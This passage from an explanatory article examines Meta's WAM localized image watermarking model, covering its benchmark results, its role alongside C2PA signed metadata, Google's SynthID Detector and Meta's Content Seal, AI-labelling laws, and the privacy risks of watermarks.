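MaskWM also did better than WAM at reading and outlining small areas, including up to five messages in areas that each covered 5% of the image. To separate the messages, Hu and colleagues grouped touching marked pixels, whereas WAM groups pixels whose decoded messages are similar. Grouping by position would merge two adjoining areas from different sources. Their test did not include this case because its five areas were spaced apart. Both systems can leave visible artifacts, particularly on smooth backgrounds.

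### A benchmark of 55 edits

Yao and colleagues judged WAM much more harshly in September 2026, after applying 55 edits to 800 locally marked images. Even on unedited images, WAM read only 70.2% of bits correctly and its maps had an IoU of 0.293, compared with 97.3% and 0.902 for MaskWM. They concluded that none of the five systems they tested was ready for reliable production use.

Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Garandor, an Edinburgh company, although none of the systems tested is Garandor's. WAM's developers, Sander and colleagues, cropped locally marked images in one test, and in another they flipped, compressed and changed the contrast of images with five local marks. The seven authors wrongly write that the developers did not apply further edits when testing locally marked images.

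WAM's score on unedited images conflicts with earlier measurements. Its developers correctly read about 97% of the bits from regions covering 10% of the image, and Hu and colleagues, who had reason to look for weaknesses, also found it accurate on small regions.

An unusually faint mark could explain the difference. In the benchmark, WAM's images had an average PSNR of 62.5 dB, but this counts all the untouched pixels outside the marked region, which covered only about 11% of the picture. If $q$ is the marked share, the PSNR inside the region is approximately

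$$\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{region}} = \mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{image}} + 10\log_{10} q \approx 62.5 - 9.5 = 53\ \text{dB}.$$

That is some 15 dB fainter than in WAM's own paper. The typical change to a pixel value would be about half a step out of 255, rather than three steps. The same calculation gives about 40 dB for MaskWM and 47 dB for PixelSeal, close to what their developers reported. So the benchmark seems to have tested MaskWM and PixelSeal at their usual strength, and WAM at less than a fifth of its own.

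The calculation uses averages and is approximate, and Yao and colleagues do not state WAM's strength setting in the paper or its appendix. Outside testers choose their own settings. For example, ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.watermark_anything.wrapper*, part of another watermark benchmark, sets the strength to 1.5 by default instead of 2. But a PSNR of 53 dB would correspond to a strength of roughly 0.4, far below the lowest value that WAM's developers tested. The benchmark's comparison of WAM with MaskWM remains unsettled until someone repeats it at a known strength.

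When Yao and colleagues replaced the marked region itself with AI-generated content, WAM could no longer read the message, but the IoU of its map rose from 0.293 to 0.906. They take this to mean that WAM can locate the region even after losing the message. But WAM had not marked the new pixels, so a correct map should have shown the region as unmarked. The extractor may be reacting to traces of editing as well as to the watermark, which would cause false alarms on edited pictures. The 0.04% false positive rate in WAM's main test applies to unedited photographs.

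## What WAM adds to image provenance, and what it leaves unsolved

If WAM reads every mark correctly, someone checking the photograph with the pasted figure would know that the figure carries a mark and the background does not. They would probably also want to know who put the mark there and whether the photograph is true. WAM can help with the first question only if somebody keeps a register of messages, and it cannot help with the second.

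A watermark is evidence of a picture's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people changed it. It doesn't show whether the picture or its caption is accurate. A genuine photograph of a flood still carries its camera's watermark when someone reposts it with the wrong year and country, and an AI-made diagram of the heart may be accurate even though it carries an AI tool's watermark.

### What a message can identify

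A WAM message is a number with no built-in meaning. To learn that message 2,417,006,311 belongs to a particular AI image tool, a checker needs a list that matches numbers to tools, which WAM does not include. Companies that use the same public weights would also have to agree on who uses which numbers, because the mark does not show whose list to consult.

A 32-bit message can identify a tool or an account, but it is too short to give every picture on a large service its own number. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. If those files carried 32-bit messages instead, about 42 of them would share each message. If the messages were chosen at random, there would be an even chance of a duplicate among the first 77,000 files.

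### What signed metadata records

Content Credentials hold much more information. These signed metadata follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and can record the camera or software used, the edits made and whether AI made the picture. Adobe Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras support them. The signature lets software check which key signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature does not make the record true. The signer may have left something out or stated something false.

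The provenance record is as easy to lose as any other metadata. Even if it stays in the file, it normally contains a hash (a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes) that no longer matches once someone re-encodes the picture.

C2PA therefore also allows a watermark to link a picture to its record, so that if the metadata is lost, software can use the number in the watermark to find a stored copy. WAM could do this for a modest collection of pictures. Its 32-bit message could not hold the signature itself, because the kind that Nemecek and colleagues used takes 512 bits.

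### When the record and the watermark disagree

Using both signed records and watermarks does not help if nobody compares the results. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, marked them with PixelSeal, and then produced versions whose signed records mentioned only ordinary editing. The signatures were valid and the AI watermarks were readable, so the images passed each check separately. The C2PA specification does not require a signer to declare that AI made the picture, so the team did not have to break any cryptography.

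The researchers also tested a joint check that compares the record with the watermark. It correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped slightly or degraded like screenshots. The comparison is therefore simple once a checker has the right detector, but the test used a single watermark whose message the researchers already knew. An outside checker would need a detector for every watermark in common use, and Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed service that compares the two kinds of evidence.

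A watermark counted as present if at least 75% of its bits were right. With PixelSeal's 256 bits, an unmarked image has almost no chance of passing by luck. With WAM's 32 bits, random guessing would pass about once in 286 attempts. A joint check that used WAM should therefore rely on WAM's separate presence score or require more correct bits.

WAM's map could make the comparison more precise. Suppose a photographer states in an image's record that she used an AI tool to replace a patch of sky. A detector that gives one answer per picture would find the tool's watermark and appear to confirm the record, even if the tool had made the whole scene. A map could show whether the watermark was only in the sky. Nemecek and colleagues did not test this, because each of their images was watermarked either everywhere or nowhere.

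### Google's detector

Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* on 7 October that Google was opening its SynthID Detector to the public. The free website checks images, video and audio for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google said that support for Apple would follow soon. WAM's users would have to organize this kind of cooperation between AI companies themselves.

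Fact-checkers at Snopes helped expose a widely shared fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed by finding a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

Like WAM, Google's detection portal can point to part of a picture. It highlights the parts most likely to carry a watermark, according to *SynthID Detector*, the May 2025 post that introduced an early version to journalists and researchers. Google's published sample result for the 2026 version reads "was made or edited with Google AI". As Constantin notes, such a result doesn't show whether AI made the whole file or only changed it.

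Two weeks after the launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had given this kind of result for five images shared by politicians. The people who posted them said they had not used AI to make or edit the images. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A map of the suspected marks would help in disputes like these, because a person might use an editing tool that changes only a small area and not think of the picture as AI-made.

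In January, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check an altered photograph that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said the changes were made with Google's AI tools, but in the third test it ruled those tools out. The error may have come from the chatbot rather than the watermark reader, but a user could not tell which.

### Meta's own watermarks

Meta's engineers said in November 2025 that the company watermarks some of the video on its platforms. Their first version increased the data needed to stream a video by about 20%, so Meta began choosing which frames to watermark. They name VideoSeal, a related Meta model, as an example of current methods but do not mention WAM.

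WAM belongs to Meta Seal, a suite of open watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text that Meta presents as research software. Meta's product for AI-made images is called Content Seal. In July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) announced that images made with the new Muse Image generator in the Meta AI app or on its website would carry this mark. Meta does not specify in the announcement which watermarking model Content Seal uses, and it names no product that uses WAM there, in its engineering post or on the Meta Seal page.

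Meta said that a Content Seal mark stays intact when someone crops, compresses, resizes or screenshots the picture. Within days, the Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026) reported a test of that claim in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. Meta's preview detector recognized all 40 of their original pictures but missed 55% after they cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be between 40% and 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

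The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argued that Meta should have used Google's system instead, and compared Content Seal to "a less accessible and reliable version of SynthID". Users have a strong reason to want a shared system, since they now have to try both companies' detectors on a suspicious picture. Meta replied to Reuters about cropping but did not address its choice to build a separate system.

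Pierre Fernandez, one of WAM's lead authors, had earlier justified building separate tools by saying that some existing video watermarks "weren't open or reproducible", while others were too slow or too easily damaged by compression (The Express Tribune, *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos*). His point about openness supports releasing WAM and the rest of Meta Seal. It is a weaker defence of Content Seal, because Meta did not offer that system's code or weights in its announcement.

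### What labelling laws require

Sander and colleagues write that rules in the United States, California, the European Union and China all make watermarking compulsory or recommend it. The laws now in place are less specific than that:

| Law | Applies from | Main marking duty | Role of watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Mark AI output so that software can recognize it | One of several methods listed in the Act's preamble |
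| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images and offer a free detection tool | No particular method required |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels in many situations and a hidden label in the metadata | Encouraged but not compulsory |

Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) noted that Meta's launch came close to the EU date. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed more time for AI systems already on the market. The EU has a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. Google agreed to sign it in July 2026 (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, 2026). A December 2025 draft of the code called for companies to combine metadata with an invisible watermark.

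The Californian law covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden disclosure giving the provider's name, the AI system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. WAM's 32-bit message is far too short to hold all this, but the law lets a provider supply the details through a link to a permanent website. The message could in principle identify an image's record on that site, though it can distinguish only a limited number of images.

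The paper refers to a White House executive order but cites a July 2023 document in which AI companies made voluntary commitments. The order followed in October 2023 and directed the government to study labelling methods, including watermarks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the paper's American reference is out of date. The paper also mentions a Californian bill without citing its text.

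None of these three laws requires the mark to show which part of a picture AI made, so a company can comply without WAM's most distinctive feature. The EU duty covers pictures that AI has manipulated as well as generated, but it exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. California requires a provider's detection tool to recognize pictures that the provider's AI has altered.

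Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label, but will not require labels on minimally edited images. WAM could help measure how much of a picture AI had changed, but not whether the change is important.

### Who can check and who can write

Anyone can download WAM, inspect how it works and add its marks to pictures without asking Meta. A newspaper could run the extractor on its whole archive without sending the pictures to another company. Users of Google's detector have to sign in and upload their files. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google deletes the uploads after returning a result, keeps a signature of the media for 24 hours and bars bulk queries.

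The same openness makes WAM's messages weak evidence of who wrote them. Its embedder will write any 32-bit message, including one assigned to somebody else. Someone could put an AI tool's mark on a genuine photograph and then dismiss it as fake. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have studied forgery as a general weakness of watermarking systems. A signed C2PA record at least ties a statement to a particular key, even if the statement is false.

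A company could train its own version of WAM at modest cost and keep the weights private. Outsiders would then depend on that company to check pictures, much as they depend on Google for SynthID. Keeping the weights private also doesn't prevent all attacks. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns of tools advertised as able to remove SynthID marks.

### Tracing people and trusting unmarked pictures

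Sander and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to trace political opponents, and secretive companies could use them to find whistleblowers. WAM makes this concern more serious because it can read a watermark from a small piece of an image. If a company put a different message in each employee's copy of a confidential image, it might still identify an employee who leaked only a small crop. With only a few hundred employees to check, the company could match even a damaged message.

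Sam Gregory, who directs the human-rights organization WITNESS, raised a related objection before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023. He argued that people need to know how AI contributed to a picture, but should not have to reveal who made it. That condition would allow a register of AI tools but not one of individual users.

The WAM paper also warns that it is unclear how companies should disclose detection results, which could lead to a closed system of detectors. People may put too much trust in pictures without a detected mark, which may have lost their mark or come from an AI model that adds none. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking. A negative result from WAM rules out even less, because its extractor detects only WAM marks.

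Sander and colleagues nevertheless believe that the benefits of watermarking outweigh the risks, citing its use in tracing fake news and protecting intellectual property. They do not try to measure either the benefits or the risks. The balance depends largely on what the messages stand for. A number that identifies an AI tool gives readers useful information with little risk to anyone's privacy, while one that identifies a user creates the danger that the authors and Gregory describe. WAM writes both in the same way, and a person who receives a marked picture cannot tell which kind it carries without access to the register.
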